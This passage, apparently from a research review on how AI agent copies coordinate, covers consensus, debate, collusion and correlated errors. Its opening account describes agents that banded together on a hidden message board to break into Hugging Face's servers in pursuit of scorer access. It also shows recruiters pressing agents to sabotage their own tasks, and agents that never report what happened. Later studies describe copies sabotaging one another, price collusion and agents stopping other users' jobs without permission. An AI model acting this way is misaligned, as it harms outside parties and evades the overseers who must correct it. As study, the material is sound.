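At 06:00 on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. By 16:00, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board since well before the attack had taken part in it, some perhaps only briefly.

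Few agents seem to have joined because they were told to. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to identify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. By its count, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' traces, and 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. Only 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels closely, but the large gap suggests that agents joined more because of a common aim than because of central direction.

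*The Hugging Face cascade* compares the spread of the attack with the economist Timur Kuran's theory of revolutions, in which each person joins once enough others have. In a simulation where every agent needed to see the same number of participants before joining, participation rose from 20% to 90% in about 20 minutes. When that number varied widely among agents, the rise took about 13 hours. The actual rise took ten hours, so the post concludes that the agents differed in their willingness to act, even though almost all ran on the same model.

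That conclusion depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The post had only two measurements of participation, and it treated each round of the simulation as seven minutes, based on how fast one agent copied a mailbox. Agents had no running count of how many others had joined. Some may have waited because they were busy with another project or hadn't yet read about the latest breakthrough. Although the slow spread shows that copies of one model need not all switch at once, it does not show that they had different values.

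### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent might disable the program it was supposed to attack to see whether the system would replace it with an easier one. If the system didn't, the agent could no longer complete its task. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

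Recruiters could be insistent. One told a hesitant agent that it had nothing left to lose, that the result would save "hundreds" of others, and that it should keep its promise. The agent had asked for a delay but then reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead. Another volunteer, which still had a very large budget, worried about throwing away its chance of success, but other agents persuaded it to continue.

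The harm was limited to some runs ending early. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its system and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents went from expressing concern to warning everyone not to repeat the test. Another time, seven agents stopped within five minutes while volunteers were trying a risky technique, but the investigators did not confirm that the experiments caused this.

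Such behaviour resembles Shulman's superorganism, in which copies sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Wijk and colleagues also saw no sign of agents doing only their own tasks and leaving the common work to others. Agents often shared discoveries that could not help them, and they rarely traded favours explicitly.

The agents only partly resembled Shulman's superorganism, whose members would not have needed recruiters to press them. Many volunteers thought they had already failed, so they were giving up little, and several considered what they might lose before agreeing. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the danger to its score too great.

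### Where the coordination failed

The rules worked only when agents gave one another time to use them. One agent announced a high-stakes plan and said it would proceed unless someone vetoed it, then took silence as consent after about 40 seconds. Agents learned of new messages only when they checked the board, so the short window made the veto meaningless.

Agents also overwrote one another's work. One discovered that a shared repository had changed despite its HOLD, so a job it had prepared would now run the wrong thing. It could not tell whether the other agent was careless or hostile. OpenAI describes another agent that posted automatic updates to a shared channel at least every few minutes, which blocked a queue that others needed. The other agents complained that it had ignored their requests to pause.

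An agent that sounded confident in a message could mislead many others at once. When some of the agents' systems began restarting without warning, one agent saw a pattern in a few cases, predicted the next restart and told a team to prepare for it. The prediction was wrong, and other agents soon showed why. Later, another agent made a similar forecast and persuaded colleagues to rush an experiment, but the wave of restarts it predicted didn't happen.

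At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. The investigators think an outside process ended those agents' runs, but do not know what it was. All eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack were inactive by early that day. Work on Hugging Face fell sharply well before the company shut out the remaining agents.

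Many ordinary members disappeared at the same moment as the leaders, and the remaining agents had less reason to continue because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. The organization's decline therefore does not show that it needed its leaders to function. At least one new coordinator was active on 13 July, and it was the first agent known to sign its messages. A later group rediscovered the board and also began signing its messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems. As in Carlini's compiler project, shared records let new agents continue after the earlier ones had stopped.

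It is unclear how much the organization achieved. Its members never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period Wijk and colleagues studied. The investigators believe the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, and some experiments did require one agent to fail while others watched. But the investigators are unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

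### Objections that stayed on the board

Many agents recognized that they were doing something wrong. One noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what agents did.

Some agents, however, read the board, judged the attack unethical and declined to join. One continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI reports that a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

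In the clearest case of restraint, an agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first agent obeyed. The veto came under the name 38148c, the same name as the agent that had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Deceiving a person seems to have troubled 38148c more than breaking into a company's computers. The veto held because the first agent had asked for one and waited for an answer, which nobody had done for the attack itself.

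A search of all the traces found only between three and six agents that considered alerting people to the cheating or the attack, and none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others thought they had no one to tell, but they did not look for a way to report, although the same population had spent days trying to get around far harder obstacles. Some agents raised their concerns on the board instead, where one called for urgent containment after finding a private key in a log. Diffusion of responsibility may have contributed, since each agent could see that hundreds of others knew what was happening.

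The search used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could have missed some examples, but it would have had to miss many to change the conclusion. An agent's refusal to take part in the attack did not alert OpenAI or Hugging Face.

### How far the organization was emergent

The organization was emergent in the sense that nobody at OpenAI planned the board, appointed the coordinators or wrote the rules. But people had created most of the conditions for it by giving many agents impossible tasks, running them at the same time on a service they could all reach, and letting some continue for days. Agents with harder tasks and more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board.

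Training had also prepared them. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool improvised ways to communicate, and training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The model was also in training while the earlier message boards were active.

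OpenAI believes the habit began when agents applied what they had learned from the official tool to settings without it. This is plausible, but OpenAI does not report a comparison with a model that had no such training. The founder's trace reads as if the founder thought of messaging on the spot, when it noticed other agents using the same service, but a trained habit could produce the same reasoning.

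The inclination to find other agents and work with them was therefore probably learned. The particular structure looks more improvised. Agents introduced the mailbox to deal with an overcrowded list, and signing became common after an accidental impersonation. The investigators could trace the mailbox's spread as one agent copied it from another. Human engineers also use holds, owners and vetoes, and the model had presumably read about them, but the agents worked out during the week which of these to use and who would do what.

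The setting mattered as well as the weights. In a later version of the test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and instructions used in OpenAI's public products. That test measured only break-ins, so it doesn't show whether agents in the safer setting would still have formed a board. Running the July test again with only solvable tasks, or with weights from before the collaborative training, would help separate the causes. OpenAI has since shut the model down and locked away its weights, and Wijk and colleagues were never able to run it.

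## How copies agree, and how they come into conflict

A group without a leader sometimes has to agree on something arbitrary. In the July incident, many mailbox formats would have worked as long as the agents all used the same one. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether copies of one model can reach such agreements without a leader, a reward for agreeing or an instruction to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

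### The pull of the majority

In each simulation, half of the agents started with the opinion "k" and half with "z". The opinions were meaningless letters because the models strongly preferred "yes" when the options were "yes" and "no". At each step, the software picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current opinions and asked it to choose one to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps.

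Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone holds the first opinion. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the curve

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. It is zero for an agent that tosses a coin and very large for one that always joins the majority.

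Suppose 60% of the agents hold the first opinion, so that m = 0.2. At β = 0.5, an agent chooses that opinion 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. At β = 1, the figure is 60%, and the majority tends to stay the same size. At β = 2, it is 69%, and the majority grows. Physicists use the same curve in a simple model of a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the rest.

The group settles at a split that reproduces itself, which means that

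m = tanh(βm).

When β is 1 or less, the only solution is an even split. Above 1, a lasting majority forms, with about 83% of the agents at β = 1.2 and about 98% at β = 2.

Full consensus requires a stronger pull. Even in a unanimous group, each agent chooses the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so asking all N agents once produces about N·e^(−2β) dissenters. This number is below 1 only if β exceeds about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

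Large groups split because this threshold rises with the number of agents, while for most models the majority force falls. Beyond the size where the two are equal, the expected time to reach consensus grows exponentially. In one simulation, 150 copies of Llama 3 70B failed to agree. The researchers divided them by opinion, let each group try again, and repeated this until the remaining groups were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

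De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could reach consensus with up to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for consensus at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models could generally reach consensus in larger groups.

The paper compares these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain, and puts that number at about 200. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of physicists' work on the subject, gives 150 to 250 people as the typical size of an informal human group. The comparison is loose because people have to remember their relationships, whereas each agent received a complete list of everyone's choices. A thousand people who could see a running count might also agree on a letter.

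De Marzo told ScienceAlert that this kind of agreement is only one basic requirement for teamwork, and that the study does not prove agents are ready for complex joint projects. The models are also old, and only one run tested GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach consensus at 1,000 agents.

A strong majority force (high β) can also keep a group committed to a bad choice, because either opinion can persist once everyone holds it. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. De Marzo also described later work in which agents that behaved well individually conformed to a harmful norm, and removing the original cause was not enough to restore the earlier behaviour.

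### When the group agrees on the wrong answer

In De Marzo and colleagues' simulations, neither opinion could be wrong. Anthropic's *hidden-profile* test measures whether a group can reach the right answer when the facts that everyone holds favour the wrong one. Suppose four copies are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each copy sees three points for A and one for B, but together they have three for A and four for B. The group will choose B only if its members share their private facts and take one another's seriously.

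Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, about hiring, investments and property. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models were right less than half the time, worse than guessing between the two options. A single copy with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the groups' difficulty lay in sharing and using the facts.

People have the same difficulty. According to Anthropic, research on human groups finds that discussion converges on what everyone already knows. Members either never mention facts that only they know, or stop pressing them once a consensus forms.

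A copy can also believe reports too readily. In another of Anthropic's tests, a copy made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the copy could identify the liar by comparing overlapping reports. With higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Making a model more sceptical would help it with the lying scout but hurt it in the hidden-profile test, where the member with an unexpected fact may be right. Anthropic points out that people have institutions for telling such cases apart. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents, by contrast, usually meet without reputations or memory of one another.

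### Why debate often adds little to a vote

If copies start with different answers, they can vote immediately or debate first. In a typical debate, each copy answers alone, reads the others' answers and arguments, and then answers again. After one or more such rounds, the copies vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote by comparing debates with a vote on the first answers. Its main tests used five copies of one small model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent for debates in which every copy saw all the others' answers.

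| Model | One copy | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 72.4 |

On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% with two rounds of debate. That difference accounts for the entire gap between the two methods, which scored the same on average across the other six sets. The results are therefore better evidence that debate added little to a vote than that it generally did harm.

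Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why debate might not help. They represent a copy's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Suppose a copy gives the right answer a weight of 6 and a wrong one a weight of 4, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees five answers, its own and four from copies with the same belief, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. On average three of the five are right, so the expected weights become 9 and 6, which still gives a 60% chance of answering correctly. A particular debate can move the belief either way, but on average the copy is no more likely to be right than before.

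A vote does better because it combines the copies' first answers. If five copies are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, though, which reduces this gain.

The argument assumes that a copy treats other answers as votes and gives no extra weight to convincing reasoning. Choi and colleagues tested what would happen if correct answers had more influence by stopping copies from changing an answer once it was right. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 71% to 83%, but it requires knowing the right answer in advance. A more practical rule let copies keep an answer that matched the previous majority. It raised the two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the result of voting without debate.

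Later work looks for conditions under which debate does help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses Choi and colleagues' result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the effect of debate on a vote into three parts. Debate improves the result when the group adopts a correct answer that only a minority gave, or reaches a correct answer that no agent gave at first. It worsens the result when the group abandons a correct majority answer.

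Suppose a majority vote among the copies gets 70 of 100 questions right. On 15 others, at least one copy has the right answer, and on the last 15 none does. If debate leads the group to adopt 6 of the correct minority answers, find 1 new correct answer and abandon 4 correct majority answers, the group ends up with 73 right. Adopting correct minority answers can add at most 15, so debate helps little when all the copies make the same mistake and there is no such answer to adopt.

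Zhao and colleagues compared debates among four copies with a vote among 20 independent answers, using about the same amount of computation for each. With the small model Qwen3 4B, debate averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions and the vote averaged 71.6%. Most of that difference came from 60 questions about moral scenarios, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by less than a point on average. The researchers also got more correct minority answers by slightly altering each debater's weights, but this meant the debaters were no longer exact copies.

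In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead start the debate with a more varied selection of answers from the same model. They also train the model to state its confidence accurately and to consider other copies' confidence. They report that these methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of questions.

Both ideas come from research on people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, many people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. Starting with several views can reduce the pressure to conform. People who decide together also use tone and facial expression to judge how sure the others are, but copies debating in text have only the words.

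A copy's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and an expert, judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. After two rounds, judgments that copies made with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those made with 60% to 70% confidence.

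The second round mostly repeated the first. Ji measured how far each new argument was from the closest earlier material, using a model that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and the typical distance was small. This makes sense because all three copies had the same evidence from the start. Even so, copies that could read the earlier discussion were right 83.6% of the time on one set of claims, compared with 78.8% when it was hidden from them. A copy may benefit without new evidence if another copy points out something it overlooked.

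The panel's accuracy on scientific claims also varied with the speaking order, from 73% to 81%. The first speaker tended to pull the others towards the verdict its role favoured.

### Copies with incompatible instructions

Copies in a debate answer the same question, but Anthropic also tested copies with incompatible instructions, a situation modelled on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of one model to convert the same Python program into another language, and gave each copy a different target language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed.

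In every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, where one copy locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a solution; and unsettled.

About 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some kind of settlement within two hours. However, the Mythos models often locked the other copies out before negotiating, so greater capability did not simply make the copies more peaceful.

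Shared weights may have made the conflict worse, because a copy that retaliated against interference faced opponents inclined to do the same. But a copy inclined to propose a truce was also likely to find the others willing to accept one. This similarity could help explain why nearly all of Mythos 5's runs ended the same way.

When copies made peace, they often apologized, undid the damage and asked a person to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which programming language made the program run best. The copy assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reasoned that it should not appear to be doing so. The other two copies accepted defeat and abandoned their own users' instructions. People also use contests to settle disputes, but employees with contradictory orders would normally be expected to ask whoever gave the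 orders.

### Collusion, defection and crowding

Agreement among copies can also harm people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a pricing game in which all bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. In standard theory, customers in such a market buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When they had a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

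Without a private channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but it is weaker evidence because competing sellers with the same costs can end up at the same price too. To tell collusion from competition, a reader would need to know how far the price stayed above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

The agents were less successful at maintaining cooperation in a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose two players get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they betray one another, but if only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If two copies always make the same choice, they can only get 3 each or 1 each, so a copy that could rely on this would cooperate. Although Anthropic's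 agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

The flooded job queue described earlier is a similar failure. Each agent improved its own chances of getting a job through by asking more often, but when all of them did, almost no jobs got through. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing the system, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

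### What a shared reward taught Avalon-M1

Avalon-M1's training gave every member of a company the same reward, and its agents became more helpful to their teammates. The share of companies in which a specialist planned or offered to help another rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But when Zarov and colleagues tested successive versions of the model in games outside its training, some kinds of cooperation declined.

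One was the *stag hunt*, a game about trust. Eight agents each chose between hunting a stag, which required at least six hunters, and catching a hare, which guaranteed 4 tokens. A successful stag hunt paid more than the hare, but agents who joined a failed one got fewer than 4 tokens. During training, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Groups succeeded in an average of 2.97 of three rounds at the start and 1.47 at the end.

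The agents talked more about safety but no more about their own interests. The share that mentioned the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to almost all. Such caution can be self-fulfilling. If each of the other seven agents independently chooses the stag 56% of the time, there is only about a 34% chance that at least five of them will choose it together. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile only if its payoff is at least about three times the hare's.

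The agents' choices were probably not independent, though. If they had been, groups would have succeeded in only about 0.7 rounds out of three on average. The higher figure suggests that members of a group tended to choose alike, so some groups kept hunting together while others gave up.

In the *public goods game*, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each agent does better by keeping its money while the others contribute. Contributions were 49% of the agents' money early in training, rose to 81% halfway through, fell to 31% and ended at about 51%. Later versions usually started generously and gave less as the game went on. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

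Human players behave similarly. In experiments Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, people gave less as the rounds went on when they could not punish those who gave little, and much more when they could. The ability to enforce cooperation mattered more than the players' initial generosity for both Avalon-M1 and people.

Other games gave mixed results. When agents shared a fishery and knew how much they could safely catch, they asked for close to that amount and the fish never ran out. This contrasts with the flooded job queue, perhaps because the fishing agents had a stated limit to follow. When two teams competed, later versions spent far less than earlier ones on harming their rivals, but they put almost nothing into a fund that would have helped both teams.

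In another game, a crew of eight was running out of air, and two members had to leave so that the others could survive. With earlier versions of the model, enough agents left in every run. In 2 of the final version's 30 runs, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out. One agent had offered to go "if the group thinks I should", but the group never decided.

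Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. Cooperation held up when the game enforced or directly rewarded it, and declined when it depended on trust. One possible reason is that members of Avalon-M1's companies always shared the same reward, so they never needed to trust a teammate with different interests. The results come from a single training run, and a run with different tasks might have had the opposite effect.

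### One agent for each user

Copies may also have different aims because they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone, called the coordinator, with teams in which every user had their own agent. The comparison covered four settings where people shared a resource: researchers with a computing budget, programmers with a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients with a clinic's calendar, and groups with a food order or a booking.

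All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The table gives scores for two models. Scores for the budget and the code queue are percentages of the best possible result, and scores for the clinic are the percentage of urgent patients handled successfully.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
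| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

The coordinator had an advantage because it received every user's request in one context. The agents in these teams could message one another but often didn't. With the computing budget, many never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents also rarely considered whose job mattered most to the group.

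Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models responded to the competition by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Agents on Opus 5 never did this. Although users whose jobs were stopped might object, runs with this interference usually produced a better total result because the budget went to fewer jobs and more of them finished.

In the clinic, sending messages sometimes made teams less successful. Teams of Opus 5 agents handled 81% of patients successfully when they could only read and write shared notes, and 70% when they could also send messages. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the team failed that patient, some agent had all the facts in 80% of cases, so missing information was not the main problem for Opus 5. As in the hidden-profile test, teams could fail even when the facts they needed were somewhere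 in the group.

Messages about group orders often arrived too late. In at least 94% of runs, agents sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Orders respected the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had read it first, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not. Agents also overrode one another's changes in most runs and often made unsupported claims about what a user wanted, although the judge that counted these claims was itself a Claude model.

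The best remedy depended on what had gone wrong. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when an extra agent told the others which jobs were most valuable. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what other callers reported raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%.

Letting only a lead place group orders made no clear difference to whether they succeeded. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders by Opus 5 teams, 46% succeeded without any change, 47% succeeded with a lead, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked an order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. Human groups often rely on someone remembering to ask whether everyone is ready, but software can make an agent read the replies before it acts.

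## Shared mistakes and what they do to voting and approval chains

A vote among copies of one model can correct a mistake only if most of the copies don't make it. *Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how often two copies are wrong on the same items beyond what chance would produce. If each copy is wrong with probability p, and both are wrong together with probability q, then

ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

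Let p be the probability that each of two copies is wrong on an item, q the probability that both are wrong, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If the copies err independently, q equals p² and ρ is 0, and if they are always wrong on the same items, q equals p and ρ is 1. Two copies that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong 4% of the time at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1.

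Correlation limits what extra judges can add. Score each of n judges 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let σ² be the variance of each score. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance of their average score is

(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the *effective number*, the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the average of the n correlated judges. Nine judges at ρ = 0.5 are as reliable as 1.8 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no panel, however large, is more reliable than two independent judges.

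### Three reviewers and two screeners

Suppose three copies review a program and each misses 20% of its faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the faults. If they instead make the same judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise, all three miss 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8%, or 10.4%, which is 13 times as many. A developer who tested only one copy would not see the difference, because each copy still misses 20%.

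Shared mistakes weaken a majority vote less. A majority of three independent reviewers misses 10.4% of the faults (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), and this rises to 15.2% if the three act as a single reviewer half the time. Shared mistakes do the most damage when a team relies on at least one reviewer to notice a problem.

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of approving projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs approval at every level. In a *polyarchy*, approval from any one member is enough. Suppose two screeners each pass 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The table gives the share of good and bad projects that each structure accepts.

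| The two screeners | Both must approve | Either can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% of good, 4% of bad | 96% of good, 36% of bad |
| Act as one half the time | 72% of good, 12% of bad | 88% of good, 28% of bad |
| Exact duplicates | 80% of good, 20% of bad | 80% of good, 20% of bad |

When two screeners judge projects independently, an organization should require both approvals if it mainly wants to avoid bad projects, and only one if it mainly wants to avoid missing good ones. If the screeners are exact duplicates, both structures produce the same decisions, and a second approval only uses more time and tokens.

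Duplication also removes each structure's drawback. Two independent screeners who must both approve reject 36% of the good projects, while duplicates reject only 20%. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, derive a general rule from this kind of example. Shared errors do harm when a task fails only if everyone is wrong, as in a review where one objection is enough, but they help when a task fails if anyone is wrong. If two copies each write half of a program and each half is right 80% of the time, the program works 64% of the time when their errors are independent and 80% when they are fully shared.

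### How alike copies' mistakes are

Beaumaster and Schrater measured shared errors with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Each simulated player followed one of two secret conventions for interpreting hints. A model read the opening rounds of 250 games and had to work out which convention each player was using. It answered four times per game. The table covers only players who had received a hint, since only their behaviour gave evidence of their convention.

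| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three, if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

The effective number here is the number of independent copies that would all be wrong at the same time as often as the three real ones were, which is ln(all wrong)/ln(one wrong). It differs slightly from the formula above, which concerns averages, but it also ranges from 1 for duplicates to 3 for independent copies.

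The best model was wrong about a third as often as the weakest, but all three of its copies were wrong together more than half as often as the weakest model's were. Improvement seems to remove mainly the mistakes that only some copies make. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Extra reasoning didn't help. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but three copies were still worth only 1.10 independent ones.

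The copies in this test had identical prompts and evidence, so they could differ only by chance. Copies with different parts of a project in their contexts may be less likely to make the same mistakes. But copies also share habits unrelated to the evidence. Opus 5.5 chose the convention listed first in the prompt 89% of the time for players who had received no hint.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found errors that were even more alike. The study collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions whose numerical answers can only be estimated. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies' answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of thirty copies typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas averaging independent answers with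 no consistent bias on any question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into a constant part, which the model repeats every time it answers the question, and a part that varies from answer to answer. The varying parts were uncorrelated across copies, so averaging the copies' answers reduced them as expected but left the constant part unchanged. Copies can therefore share errors without communicating or influencing one another. When the copies debated for three rounds, their answers moved 93% closer together, but the constant part stayed the same.

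The models in that study had at most 72 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, and their wrong estimates were often off by a factor of more than a hundred, so the exact figure of 0.906 may not apply to stronger models on other tasks.

Giving copies different roles reduces the correlation between their errors in some cases. In Ji's panel of a sceptic, an advocate and an expert, the advocate's and expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86 overall and at least 0.67 on each of the six datasets. The sceptic's errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the advocate's and 0.65 with the expert's. With these average correlations, the panel is worth about 1.3 independent judges.

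The correlation between the sceptic and the advocate was lowest on two of the harder datasets, at 0.29 and 0.38. It was 0.98 on a third dataset, where a judge had to check four claims at once. The rules for combining the verdicts also reduced the sceptic's influence, because two matching votes settled the outcome before the sceptic could use its veto. The advocate and the expert, whose opinions were nearly the same, could therefore outvote it.

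### Different models also err alike

Using several models does not make their errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6.

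When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a similar dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points because the vote combined its answers with those of weaker judges. The panel included models as old as GPT-4o, so newer panels may behave differently.

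More accurate models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models that were both accurate. Unlike ρ, this measure includes only the questions both models got wrong, and it is the share of those on which they gave the same wrong answer.

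The same study simulated a polyarchy whose members think alike, using a job market in which each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection was a mistake. Still, an applicant turned down by one firm was much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

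Several studies compare closely related models with more distant ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had models choose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) had them check product descriptions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether pairs of models accepted the same false claims, using a simple classifier called a *probe* to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Only the first row of the table concerns true copies.

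| Study | Closest relatives compared | Their ρ | ρ between more distant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | One model trained twice from different random seeds | 0.36–0.39 | 0.24 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judges from one model family | 0.53 | 0.34 |
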